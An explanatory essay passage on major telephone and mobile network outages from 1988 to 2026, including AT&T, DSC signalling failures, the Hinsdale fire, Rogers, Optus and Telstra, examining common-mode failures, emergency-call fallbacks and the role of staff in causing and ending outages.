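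However, Wohlstetter gives no source for the claim and gets other details of the outage wrong. The chapter dates the outage to 16 January and describes the error as a confusion between AND and OR. It also states that AT&T took two weeks to find the error, although Telephony had printed Seese's explanation after one week. AT&T's report does not mention the older system, so its survival is plausible but unconfirmed.

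There is better evidence for another fallback, the long-distance networks of AT&T's competitors MCI and Sprint. These kept working, and AT&T customers could use them by dialling an access code before the number. According to Sims, AT&T's operators at first refused to tell callers about this, even when asked. The company later told operators to give the codes to residential customers who asked for them, and Allen admitted that the refusals had made the problem worse.

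Large customers found it harder to switch. One business asked AT&T to move its toll-free number to a competitor's network, but the engineers could not make the connection. Idelman Telemarketing in Omaha sent about 800 employees home. A working alternative existed throughout the outage, but AT&T had not prepared its staff or its systems to direct customers to it.

### The local outages of June and July 1991

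Local telephone companies were also installing SS7 in these years. In their networks, computers called signal transfer points relayed signalling messages between switches, and a few of them could serve millions of customers. If these computers stopped, the switches and cables still worked, but the switches could no longer set up calls with one another.

On 10 June 1991 a signalling failure in California left 2 million homes without telephone service, according to a list of outages in the University of Kansas' *Reliability*. Five more failures followed within a week in late June and early July. The table uses figures that the Deseret News took from a report by the equipment maker, DSC Communications of Texas, and Bell Communications Research. The last column shows customer minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the minutes of outage. These are upper limits because some customers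 regained service earlier than others.

| Date | Area | Customers | Duration | Customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours | 2,400 million |
| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours | 540 million |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours | 360 million |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes | 10 million |
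| 2 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 3 hours | 180 million |

The customer figures are approximate. TIME reported 6.3 million customers for the Washington region, and the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload* reported 6.7 million. The *Deseret News* total of more than 12 million appears to count Pittsburgh twice.

The Washington failure began at about 11:40 a.m. on 26 June, while the local telephone company was moving more traffic onto one of its four signalling computers. According to New York Times articles reprinted by Dispater (1991) in *Phrack World News*, the computer malfunctioned and should have shut down, leaving the others to handle its traffic. Instead it overwhelmed them with false messages. In Los Angeles on the same day, one of four signalling computers reported trouble, and its messages overloaded the other three until they froze.

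The floods of internal messages left no room for the messages that set up calls. Customers added to the load by redialling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Outages Show Hazards of New Technology*. The Los Angeles failure also caused problems at the city's emergency call centre.

Both networks used signalling computers with the same flaw, although both telephone companies at first thought that the two failures were unrelated. "Someone wins the lottery every week," said Paul Hirsch, a spokesman for Pacific Bell, the company in Los Angeles. The failure cascaded within each region, and the shared flaw made it a common-mode failure across the regions.

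According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, whose explanation Wohlstetter summarises, each outage required the faulty code, a triggering event, and the heavy weekday traffic between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. The triggers differed from place to place, but the shared busy period helps to explain why the failures began at similar times of day. It does not explain why two regions failed on the same date, which telephone executives could not explain either.

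### How the flaw reached so many networks

DSC had changed its software at the request of one customer. Its vice president Frank Perpiglia told Congress that the company normally tested software for four months before release, but had skipped the tests because the change seemed too small to need them. DSC sent the change to five of the seven regional telephone companies between December 1990 and April 1991. Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software*, a teaching case on computer ethics, includes a Washington Post report of the testimony.

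Of the 100 signal transfer points that used DSC's software, 57 had the faulty code. The companies that had outages ran slightly different versions, but all contained the flaw, so counting versions would have overstated the networks' diversity. Companies that did not use the code avoided the failures.

Perpiglia described the flaw as three incorrect binary digits. In the later report, DSC traced it to an employee who had typed a 6 instead of a D in a 23-character correction. These descriptions agree if the correction was in hexadecimal, where each character represents four binary digits, because 6 (0110) and D (1101) differ in three digits. The dates are harder to reconcile, because the *Deseret News* reported that DSC made the correction after a field test in June, two months after the distribution that Perpiglia described had ended.

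About half a dozen DSC engineers went to each affected area while 200 others looked for the fault at headquarters. On 4 July they narrowed the search to 200 lines of software, which they checked by eye, and found the error the next day. The telephone companies had restored service after each outage without removing the cause, and service in Pittsburgh failed on two consecutive days. AT&T had faced the same risk of a repeat failure in 1990 and rolled back the whole update the next day, without waiting to find the faulty line.

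By 9 July the companies had installed corrections from DSC. *TIME* reported that DSC also promised changes that would act "like a fuse on a power line" and stop small faults from becoming large ones. These changes were meant to limit the damage from faults that DSC had not yet found.

### Warnings that companies did not share

Staff at other companies might have recognised the problem sooner if they had known about the 10 June failure. FCC investigators concluded that better information sharing could have prevented or at least reduced the later outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. None of the local companies had received official notice of the others' problems. Key operations staff at Bell Atlantic, which owned the companies in Washington and Pittsburgh, appeared not to know that Pacific Bell had had an outage sixteen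 days before their own first one.

Similar equipment had also failed abroad, and American companies had not heard about those failures either. In *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*, Noam (1991), an economist who had served on New York's utility commission, told Congress that Japan and Sweden had both dealt with SS7 failures. He wanted telephone companies to report faults that might affect others, as airlines report problems with a type of aircraft.

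In 1989 a committee of the National Academies called for more diverse technology and less concentration of traffic, to reduce the industry's dependence on common equipment. After the outages of 1990 and 1991, and a power failure at an AT&T office in New York in September 1991, the government focused on reporting and shared practices.

In December 1991 the FCC set up the Network Reliability Council, whose members included the chief executives of most major American telephone companies. Two months later the FCC adopted rules for reporting any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. A company had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full written report within 30 days. Before these rules, not even the FCC had known how often major outages occurred, according to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

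The FCC's *Telephone Service Outage Reporting Requirements Strengthened* (1994) lowered the threshold for reporting outages to 30,000 customers. Outages at major airports, nuclear plants and emergency call centres became reportable whatever their size, and telephone companies had to warn the managers of an affected call centre. Each report had to assess whether the council's recommended practices had been effective. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, an industry body, analysed the reports and shared the results. The rules made it easier for companies to learn from each other's failures, but did not require them to use different software.

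### The AT&T data network outage of April 1998

By the late 1990s many banks and shops sent their data over frame relay networks, which were up to 40% cheaper than leased private lines. AT&T's frame relay network had about 145 Cisco switches. On 13 April 1998 AT&T technicians were upgrading a circuit card in one of them. The switch carried no customer traffic, so the company's engineers expected any problem to stay there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T's Data Crash Raises Some Concerns* (1998). But the switch was still connected to the network, and it began sending false messages that overloaded the other switches.

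In *AT&T Outage cause last week*, the network engineer Frankenberger (1998) summarised Cisco's published notice about the fault for colleagues. Cisco's switches could pair an active card with a standby, which took over if the active card restarted. If the new active card restarted or failed soon afterwards, the two cards could start sending control messages back and forth in a loop. On each pass, the active card also sent a message to the next switch, which eventually restarted under the load.

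Frankenberger inferred that AT&T had upgraded the cards in an order that set off this loop. He also pointed out that Cisco's notice did not make clear how trouble at one switch could spread through a large network.

According to AT&T, as reported in the IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*, monitoring software was supposed to cut off a switch that was disrupting the network, but it did not recognise the messages as false. The flood resembled normal recovery traffic because switches often sent large numbers of administrative messages when one of them was returning to service.

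Customers lost service for six to 26 hours. Some Wells Fargo cash machines stopped dispensing cash, and shops could not process card payments. AT&T did not say how many customers were affected, but estimates of its share of the frame relay market ranged from 40% to more than half. The higher figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Restores Service to Data Network Users*.

AT&T said that many customers had backup systems, but at least some of these failed. Lewis (1998), in *AT&T Problems yesterday (and continuing today...)*, wrote that his company had lost 99% of its sites in the United States and Canada, and that its dial-up backup was out at most of them too. Denninger (1998), who worked at an internet provider in Chicago, reported that the outage disabled the pagers his company used to call in engineers during an emergency. The company did not buy frame relay from AT&T, but its paging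 supplier relied on it.

Engineers traced the trouble to the interaction between two switches and worked through the night. By midnight they had restored service to half the network, according to an Associated Press report reproduced by Lewis (1998), in *AT&T Problems yesterday*. AT&T's long-distance, wireless and internet services ran on other networks and continued normally. Boring (1998), in *AT&T Problems yesterday*, relayed an Internet Week report that the company still did not know the root cause almost 24 hours after the trouble began. By 22 April Cisco had supplied corrected software for the cards and was developing further changes to contain similar faults.

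### Comparing the failures and the recoveries

| | January 1990 | June and July 1991 | April 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | The December update in all 114 switches | DSC's change in 57 signal transfer points | Cisco software in about 145 switches |
| First disturbance | Routine recovery from a hardware problem | Various, including a routine change to equipment | Upgrade of a card in an idle switch |
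| Path of spread | Genuine call messages, closely spaced | False maintenance messages | Looping control messages |
| Defence that failed | Duplicate processor | Other signalling computers in the region | Monitoring software |
| What ended the outage | Less signalling traffic; rollback the next day | Restoration in each region; corrected software later | Isolation of the source; corrected software later |
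| Who ended it | AT&T network staff and Bell Labs engineers | Telephone company staff, with help from DSC | AT&T engineers, with corrections from Cisco |

The three failures spread in such different ways that one simple safety rule would not have stopped them all. In 1991 and 1998, a faulty machine stayed connected and flooded the others, so disconnecting it sooner should have helped. In 1990, the switches disconnected themselves when they detected damage, and the failure spread when they returned to service. A designer who had learned only from the 1990 failure might have made switches slower to shut down, which would have been the wrong change for preventing the 1991 failure.

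In these outages, the backups failed because they had the same fault or received the same flood of messages. In 1990 and 1998, the trouble also began in procedures for recovering from faults. This supports Perrow's argument that safety devices can cause accidents by adding connections, although three well-known cases can't show whether such devices cause more accidents than they prevent.

People ended all three outages, and they usually restored service before they understood the fault. AT&T's engineers stabilized the network in 1990 before they found the faulty "break" statement. In 1991, the telephone companies restored service in their regions days before DSC found the wrong character, and in 1998 half the network was running again while the root cause was still unknown. To restore service, staff needed to see what the machines were doing and be able to reduce traffic or isolate equipment.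 A full diagnosis mattered more for preventing a repeat, though AT&T prevented one in 1990 by rolling back its software before the diagnosis was complete.

Network staff and software engineers were too slow to stop the first failures from spreading, because in 1990 a switch could fail within seconds of receiving the wrong pair of messages. They helped by ending outages that had already become large.

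People also helped cause the failures. Programmers wrote the faulty code, DSC's managers decided to skip the tests, and AT&T's technicians upgraded a connected switch on a busy Monday afternoon. In September 1997 an AT&T employee loaded the wrong data into a signalling processor and disrupted toll-free calls for 90 minutes, according to Schneider and colleagues. They doubted that automating such jobs would solve the problem, because it would replace operators' errors with errors in the design of the automatic controls. The outages support their doubt, but three cases are too few to show which kind of error does more harm.

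### How many similar faults stayed small?

The outages of 1990, 1991 and 1998 are well known because they became large. To estimate how likely a shared fault is to spread, an analyst would also need to know how often such faults caused trouble without spreading widely.

The faulty AT&T software ran on 114 switches for about a month before the outage, or roughly 3,400 switch-days, including the busy Christmas season. AT&T described the brief recovery in New York as typical maintenance that callers would not normally notice, so there were probably many other recoveries that month. Some may have disabled a single processor whose duplicate then took over. Others may have started a cascade that stopped after one or two switches. AT&T's report does not give a count of either, so the chance that one recovery would bring down the network could have been one in ten or one in many thousands.

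DSC's faulty change had likewise been in use for at least several weeks before the first outage in June, if Perpiglia's dates are right. At most of the 57 signal transfer points, a trigger may never have occurred during heavy traffic. The San Francisco failure affected millions of customers but lasted only four minutes, while the one in Washington lasted eight hours. The *Deseret News* does not explain the difference. Pacific Bell's staff had already been through two outages in Los Angeles and may have known what to do. Lighter traffic or luck could also explain it.

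In the GAO's survey, telephone companies reported 198 outages from software problems in 1990 and 1991, but only ten outages from any cause affected 500,000 customers or more, so most of the software failures were far smaller than the famous ones. The survey included only outages that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. It therefore left out faults that a duplicate processor or an alert technician contained quickly. It also left out the San Francisco failure, which affected 2.4 million customers but lasted less than 15 minutes.

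## Telephone outages that staff could not see or reach

Network staff were able to end the software outages of 1990 to 1998 because they could watch the failing switches and send them commands. In several other outages, staff could do neither for hours. In the earlier cases, either nobody was in the building or nobody was looking at the alarms. In the later ones, plenty of engineers were available, but they could reach the broken equipment only through the network that had failed.

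### The Hinsdale exchange fire of May 1988

Illinois Bell's exchange in Hinsdale, a suburb of Chicago, connected about 42,000 local lines and was a gateway for long-distance, mobile and data traffic. Wiggins (1989), in *Economic Consequences of the Hinsdale, Illinois Bell Fire of May 8, 1988*, counts 30 other exchanges that routed calls through it. Several technicians worked in the building during the week, but it was usually empty at weekends. Its alarms went to a centre in Springfield, more than 200 miles away, where one technician watched 41 unattended exchanges.

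On Sunday 8 May 1988 a fire broke out in cable trays under the first-floor ceiling of the Hinsdale central office. The *Hinsdale Central Office Fire Final Report* (1989), by the Illinois State Fire Marshal and the Illinois Commerce Commission, concluded that the metal sheath of one cable had probably touched a power cable with damaged insulation. The damage most likely happened when contractors pulled out old cables earlier that year. Illinois Bell technicians had heard sparking in March, and one recalled a contractor saying he had wrapped a damaged cable in tape. The contractor's foreman denied that his company had damaged anything.

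The inquiry reconstructed the next hour from the alarm logs:

- **3:50 p.m.** Springfield received a power alarm and a fire alarm, which cleared three minutes later. The same thing happened at 3:59. Any interruption of mains power at Hinsdale also set off the fire signal, so the technician took both for power cuts, which were common.
- **4:20 p.m.** A third fire alarm arrived, and this time it did not clear. The technician called the duty supervisor. Company procedure required him to call the Hinsdale fire department, and he did not.
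- **4:24 p.m.** The supervisor sent a technician from a nearby exchange. At about 4:30 he tried to telephone two fire departments, but both lines were out of order.
- **4:52 p.m.** The technician arrived and saw smoke. The telephone in the lobby was dead, and so was the mobile phone in his car. He stopped a passing driver and asked him to report the fire.
- **4:58 p.m.** The message reached the fire department, which was five blocks away, 38 minutes after the alarm.

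The fire had cut off the telephone service needed to report it. A call from Springfield at 4:21 might still have got through, but ten minutes later it was too late to telephone.

The exchange's backup power then made the fire harder to fight. Mains electricity, two diesel generators and large batteries all fed the burning cables, and there was no master switch. Firefighters put the flames out with water several times, but sparks reignited them. The fire went out as soon as they disconnected the last of the power, at about 7:15 p.m. The inquiry estimated that a simple shutdown procedure could have ended the fire up to two hours earlier.

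The fire burned an area of only 30 by 40 feet, but its corrosive smoke ruined equipment across the whole floor. About 38,000 customers lost local service, and the fire disrupted calls or data for more than half a million. It also cut most of the lines between Chicago's airports and their regional air traffic control centre, which delayed flights by up to two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

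Illinois Bell could route traffic between other exchanges around Hinsdale, and it set up a temporary microwave link. It could not reroute the local lines, because each one ended in that building. The company obtained a new switch that was already on its way to another telephone company. It moved 19,500 lines to the new switch by 26 May, starting with police, fire and hospital lines, and connected the rest on 5 June, four weeks after the fire.

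A technician on site would probably not have noticed the fire before the 4:20 alarm unless he was on the same floor. He could have reported it much sooner, though. When an exchange in Brooklyn caught fire in 1987, one of the three employees in the building found the fire and called the fire department. It is uncertain how much equipment a quicker call would have saved in Hinsdale. Investigators thought the smoke had most likely reached every part of the first floor by the time firefighters entered, shortly after five. Firefighters who arrived half an hour earlier would have found less smoke but had the same trouble with the power.

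The inquiry recommended sending fire alarms directly to fire stations, reviewing the workload at Springfield, simplifying the power shutdown, and giving every major exchange more than one route to the rest of the network. It also warned that direct alarms would bring false alarms, and that restarting even an undamaged electronic exchange after a shutdown could take several days. Illinois Bell began building three new alarm centres and planned to connect all its customers to backup gateways by the end of 1992. The gateways would protect calls that passed through a burnt exchange, but customers whose own lines ended there would still lose service.

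### The New York power failure of September 1991

People were in AT&T's large exchange in lower Manhattan on 17 September 1991. The day was hot, and AT&T had agreed to run the building on its own generators to relieve the city's electricity supply. The rectifiers, which convert alternating current into the direct current the switches use, shut down during the changeover. Batteries took over as intended, and calls went through normally.

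The batteries could last about six hours. Alarms showed that they were draining, but nobody responded to the alarms. The FCC found that staff had not inspected the power equipment after the switch to generators, as AT&T's rules required. The technicians who normally looked after the equipment were at a training class on power alarms. Nobody discovered the problem until late afternoon, when the batteries were nearly flat, and the exchange shut down shortly before five.

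Air traffic controllers depended on the same exchange for much of their communication. The GAO reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost the use of radar sites, radio channels and computer links, and that airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights carrying 85,000 passengers. AT&T needed more than seven hours to restore full service. The FAA's radars still worked, but their data had no other way to reach the controllers. The agency was already buying a new leased network that it expected to prevent a repeat.

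More staff might not have helped, since AT&T already had trained people and a rule specifying what they should check. Anyone who had looked at the rectifiers during those six hours could probably have prevented the outage. The batteries worked so well that customers had no reason to complain, and complaints might have alerted staff in time.

### How Rogers lost access to its own network in 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, carried its mobile, home and business services through a single set of central routers, called the core. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth of seven stages in an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information (directions for reaching other networks) outer routers could send into the core. The core routers had no limit of their own. They ran out of memory and processing capacity, and within 15 minutes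 all of them had stopped handling traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review commissioned by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, reports that Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. A risk-scoring algorithm then lowered the rating as each stage succeeded, reaching "low" by the sixth stage, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The five earlier successes were weak evidence that the sixth stage was safe, because that stage, unlike the others, removed a safeguard. Even if all the stages had been alike, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

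Engineers normally reach routers through a management network, which carries their commands and brings back error logs. Rogers ran its management network over the same core that had just failed, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most staff also used Rogers for their phones and home internet. They couldn't reach the routers or easily contact one another. Staff got to the operations centre about two hours after the outage began. Nearly three hours after that, Rogers was sending other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites so people there could make calls.

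Rogers's engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes the same night, and without the error logs the engineers could not tell which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, where the failure was obvious, but the flood was coming from the outer ones. Service then came back in stages, and Rogers counts the outage as over at 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after it began. AT&T's 1990 outage, during which engineers could still monitor the network, lasted nine hours.

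Xona Partners criticised the missing limit, the risk rating and a repair path that depended on the network being repaired. It did not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many large companies use one to save money. Rogers had trained its emergency teams every year, but the drills had not revealed that the teams lacked SIM cards and backup connections, a gap that a drill will not expose if everyone can still use the company's phones.

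### Separate management networks

After the outage, Rogers built a separate management network with its own routers and links, and added connections from other companies at important sites. If the core fails again, engineers should be able to read the logs and undo a change without travelling. The separate network also keeps engineers' commands from competing with customer traffic, and is easier to secure because customers cannot reach it. Rogers also put limits on its core routers and began building a second core, so that a failure in one would not stop both mobile and fixed services.

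A separate management network can fail together with the main one. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The company reported that its management network was down as well, and it had to send engineers to the sites, where strict physical security delayed them further. Two networks that look independent on a diagram can share a cable route, a power supply or the system that checks engineers' passwords.

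In its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the CRTC accepted that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage and noted the company's confirmation that it had carried out all the recommended measures. A drill that disconnected the core from the operations centre would be better evidence that the management network can work alone.

Sending staff to the sites worked in 2022, but slowly. Xona Partners recommend keeping people near the most critical sites and adding satellite links. A satellite link saves hours of travel when a router has the wrong settings, but somebody still has to be there if the router needs a new part.

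### AT&T Mobility's slow restart in February 2024

AT&T's mobile network failed on 22 February 2024 for a reason much like Rogers'. During night-time maintenance, staff added a piece of equipment with the wrong configuration. Within three minutes the network went into a protective mode that disconnected every device, more than 125 million of them. Staff rolled back the change in about two hours, far sooner than Rogers' staff corrected their error.

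The FCC found that customers waited at least 12 hours for full service because all the disconnected phones tried to reconnect at once and overloaded the systems that register them. If those systems could register 5,000 devices a second, 125 million devices would take about seven hours, even if every attempt succeeded the first time. Phones that fail to register try again, which adds to the queue.

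The AT&T outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Many phones displayed "SOS", meaning they could still call 911 through another company's network, but this fallback failed for other customers. AT&T restored FirstNet, its service for police and other emergency workers, before its other services.

Rogers had handled this stage better in 2022, when it let phones back onto the network gradually, without a second overload. It had learned to do this from its own outage in April 2021. The FCC found that AT&T had not tested the new equipment adequately and that no colleague had reviewed the change. AT&T then changed its procedures so that such work could not begin until someone had confirmed that the review was done. That makes the same mistake less likely, but a different mistake that disconnected every phone would create the same queue of phones trying to reconnect.

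### Why emergency calls did not move to rival networks

A mobile phone that cannot find its own company's network will usually try any compatible network for an emergency call. In principle, customers of a failed network can still get help if a rival's towers are nearby. But the phone first has to detect that its own network is unavailable, and many phones did not do so in the Canadian and Australian outages.

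Rogers' towers kept transmitting after the core network behind them had failed, so most phones stayed connected to Rogers and tried to make 911 calls on a network that could not carry them. Some calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched to Bell or Telus, Rogers' main competitors. Customers could have forced the switch by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers did not tell them. It sent its first public message more than four hours after the outage began, and took nearly as long to notify the companies that run the 911 network. The United States requires phone companies to notify 911 centres within 30 minutes of discovering such an outage.

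In September 2022, at the government's request, twelve Canadian companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls during major outages and to share equipment and staff. Xona Partners considered this a good first step but advised Rogers to test it with working towers and a failed core network, the situation that had caused the trouble. Xona also did not know whether rivals could have absorbed more than 10 million additional customers. The agreement set a target of two hours for informing the public after declaring a critical outage, which Xona thought rather long. Since February 2023, companies have also had to notify the CRTC within two hours, according to Global News.

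Australia had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. Optus, the country's second-largest telecommunications company, received a burst of routing information after an upgrade elsewhere in its parent company's international network. Unlike the Rogers routers, Optus's routers had limits meant to protect them. Around 90 routers exceeded these limits and disconnected themselves from the core, so the protection itself produced a common-mode failure. Optus had to send people to some sites to restart routers. It later reconfigured the routers to cope with such changes, according to ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024).

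About 10 million people and 400,000 businesses lost service, some for 12 hours. The outage was obvious, but Optus took much longer to establish how many emergency calls had failed. *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024) reports that Optus first counted 228 failed calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, and that the figure later rose to about 2,700. Optus's 4G and 5G towers had shut down, as they should have, so that phones would look for another network, but its 3G towers stayed on and some phones kept trying to call through them.

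A government review made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. One was that companies shut down towers that have lost their network connection, so that phones switch to another network. But a company that has lost its management network may be unable to send the shutdown command, so this remedy may fail unless the towers can shut down automatically.

### Optus in September 2025

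The next Optus failure was smaller and much harder to detect. Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia began upgrading a firewall, which controls what traffic may pass between parts of a network. An independent review by Kerry Schott for Optus's board found that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls (reported by RNZ, 2025). Ordinary calls still connected by another path, but most emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales failed.

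For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of those emergency calls failed, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that the fault may have affected 605 calls, 455 of which apparently never connected. Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, while a government official spoke of three. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026.

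Customers noticed the outage first. Some complained to Optus's call centre, but the agents did not know of any outage and did not pass the complaints on. Engineers had given early alerts only cursory attention. According to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, Optus and Nokia learned what was happening after about 13 hours. They then ended the failure in less than an hour.

Telstra, the country's largest telecommunications company, answers all Triple Zero calls and passes them to the police, fire or ambulance service. Its systems showed nothing unusual during the outage, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. A call that fails inside Optus's network leaves no record at Telstra, and the 455 missing calls over 14 hours averaged about 32 an hour across half a continent.

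Optus also used an outdated email address for its first notice to the government, according to SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. Chisholm told senators in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that his department heard about the problem at 2:45 p.m. Seven minutes later, Optus told the department that the problem was resolved and that up to ten calls had failed. Optus's first count was too low in both outages, by a factor of about 12 in 2023 and at least 45 in 2025.

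Phones again stayed connected to a network that could not carry their emergency calls, but the reason is less clear than in 2023. The 2023 fault could not recur because Optus had closed its 3G network in 2024. Everything else was working, so most phones had no obvious indication that they should switch networks. Newell reports that some emergency calls went through, but only after 40 to 60 seconds, and a caller may well hang up sooner. Schott's review did not explain why so many calls failed to switch, an omission that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, called a "sleeper issue".

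Automatic test calls would probably have revealed the failure quickly, because they check whether the service itself works, which a person watching a general alarm screen does not. Suppose a device in an affected area had called a test line every ten minutes over the same route as Triple Zero calls, and each attempt had a 75% chance of failing. The chance of the first three all getting through is 0.25³, or less than 2%, so Optus would almost certainly have had a failed test within half an hour. Optus (2026) lists more automated call testing among the changes it made after the review.

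### Whether the new Australian rules have worked

The government agreed to all the 2023 recommendations in April 2024, including a "custodian" to oversee the whole Triple Zero system. It did not set up a division for this work until October 2025, the month after the second Optus outage, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Progress Report*. The division has since arranged for a university in Sydney to test how different phones behave when their network fails. In November 2025 it was still asking companies how they notified others about Triple Zero failures, to find gaps in the rules.

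The September 2025 outage thus tested the reform when it was only half finished. Rules requiring rival networks to carry emergency calls, and a $12 million penalty for Optus's conduct in 2023, did not prevent the outage. The communications regulator took Optus to court in July 2026.

Telstra had a much larger outage that same month. On 8 July, an old server with a known fault, which supplied the time to other equipment, reset its clock to 2009. Parts of the mobile network then stopped connecting phones. The failure affected 8.8 million users and lasted two days, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* (2026). This was a common-mode failure, in which one wrong clock disabled equipment that was otherwise sound. Telstra had not classed the server as high risk.

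Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage* reports that the outage affected more than 600 emergency calls. That is about 70 per million users, compared with roughly 270 per million in the 2023 Optus outage. The lower rate is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because Telstra's network failed only in part and the two counts may not include the same kinds of call. Telstra followed up hundreds of callers to check on their welfare, as iTnews' *Telstra runs hundreds of welfare checks after mobile network outage* reports, and found a second Triple Zero fault while recovering.

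In September 2026 a Senate committee called for mandatory roaming, which would let customers use another network during an outage for ordinary calls and texts as well as emergency calls. Government senators doubted that this was the best way to protect Triple Zero, and opposition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry to finish. Roaming could also fail unless phones can tell when to leave their own network, which was the problem in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

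### Would more staff have helped?

| Outage | Time to notice | Time to restore | Fallback and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinsdale, 1988 | 38 minutes from fire alarm to fire department | Four weeks for the last local lines | Rerouting worked between exchanges; local lines had none |
| New York, 1991 | About six hours | More than seven hours | Batteries worked until they ran out |
| Rogers, 2022 | Minutes, but 14 hours to find the cause | 26 hours | Visits to sites worked slowly; many 911 calls failed to reach rivals |
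| Optus, 2023 | Outage obvious, failed emergency calls undercounted | Up to 12 hours | Visits to sites worked; about 2,700 emergency calls failed |
| AT&T Mobility, 2024 | Minutes | At least 12 hours | Rollback took two hours; re-registration was slow |
| Optus, 2025 | About 13 hours | Almost 14 hours | Most emergency calls failed to reach rivals |

The companies lost time at different stages. Optus was unaware of the problem for nearly all of its 2025 outage, Rogers spent more than half of its outage looking for the cause, and AT&T Mobility spent most of its outage readmitting phones. Another technician at AT&T Mobility could have done little about the queue of 125 million phones, but someone at Optus who took the first complaint seriously could have saved about 12 hours.

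The delay at Hinsdale is the clearest harm from having fewer people on site, since an employee in the building could have called the fire department before the lines failed. Rogers would also have benefited from staff closer to its equipment, though it would have needed them less if its management network had been working. In New York and at Optus in 2025, people were already in a position to notice the problem, but the New York technicians had other duties that day, and the Optus call centre agents had no instructions to treat a failed emergency call as urgent.

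Headcount is also a poor measure of expertise. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports Schott's finding that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing critical work. Optus is now moving its operations centre from Chennai back to Australia, a decision its chief executive said was made before the outage, according to TelSoc. At Telstra, investigators found that staff had too little expertise in the timing system, and technicians had repeatedly ignored the supplier's warnings about the fault. But the investigators also described the recovery as "organised and effective" once Telstra's full incident process was under way at 4:47 a.m.

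More staff would not have prevented most of the original faults, and people caused several of them. Workers probably damaged the cable at Hinsdale, and staff or contractors made the changes that brought down Rogers, AT&T Mobility and the Optus emergency service. Hiring more engineers to make changes may lead to more faults of this kind. A company is more likely to shorten its outages by assigning someone to check each change and monitor its effects, and by providing a way to reach the equipment that still works if the change fails.

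## What outage statistics say about people and software

Famous outages are a poor sample because most of them became famous by growing large. Counting every outage above a fixed size corrects part of that bias. American telephone companies had to report such outages to the FCC from 1992. In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorted the first two years of reports by cause, covering 303 outages between April 1992 and March 1994.

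### Two years of American outages

| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of customer minutes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25% | 14% | 2.5 hours |
| Errors by others, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24% | 14% | 6 hours |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 7% | 2.7 hours |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 2% | 2 hours |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 18% | 14 hours |
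| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 44% | 19 hours |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 1% | 8 hours |

An overload occurs when customers try to make more calls than the system can carry. Staff errors include mistakes in maintaining cables, power supplies and circuit boards, and in installing software. The software category covers only faults in the programs themselves. Kuhn had not expected these faults to cause so little downtime in a network that depended so heavily on software.

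Kuhn states that the network was available more than 99.999% of the time, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year for the average customer. The article shows no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with its data. The outages add up to 17.1 billion customer minutes over two years. The United States had roughly 150 million telephone lines, so each line lost nearly an hour a year on average, an availability of about 99.99%. Kuhn may have counted only hardware and software failures, which would give a figure close to 99.999%.

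### Staff caused outages and also ended them

Telephone companies can't do much about storms or other people's excavators, so Kuhn looked separately at outages from the three causes the companies controlled: their staff, hardware and software. Staff errors made up 44% of those outages and 60% of the downtime. Two kinds of work, maintaining power supplies and upgrading software, accounted for three-quarters of the downtime from staff errors. The errors came from looking after the machines that had long since taken over the work of connecting calls.

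Kuhn also credits people with keeping failures short, so removing people may be less attractive than these figures suggest. Network staff watched the switches around the clock and could usually change the software while a switch was running. Manufacturers could repair it from thousands of miles away. According to Kuhn, human intervention ended many failures in under an hour, and a restart often cleared a software fault temporarily.

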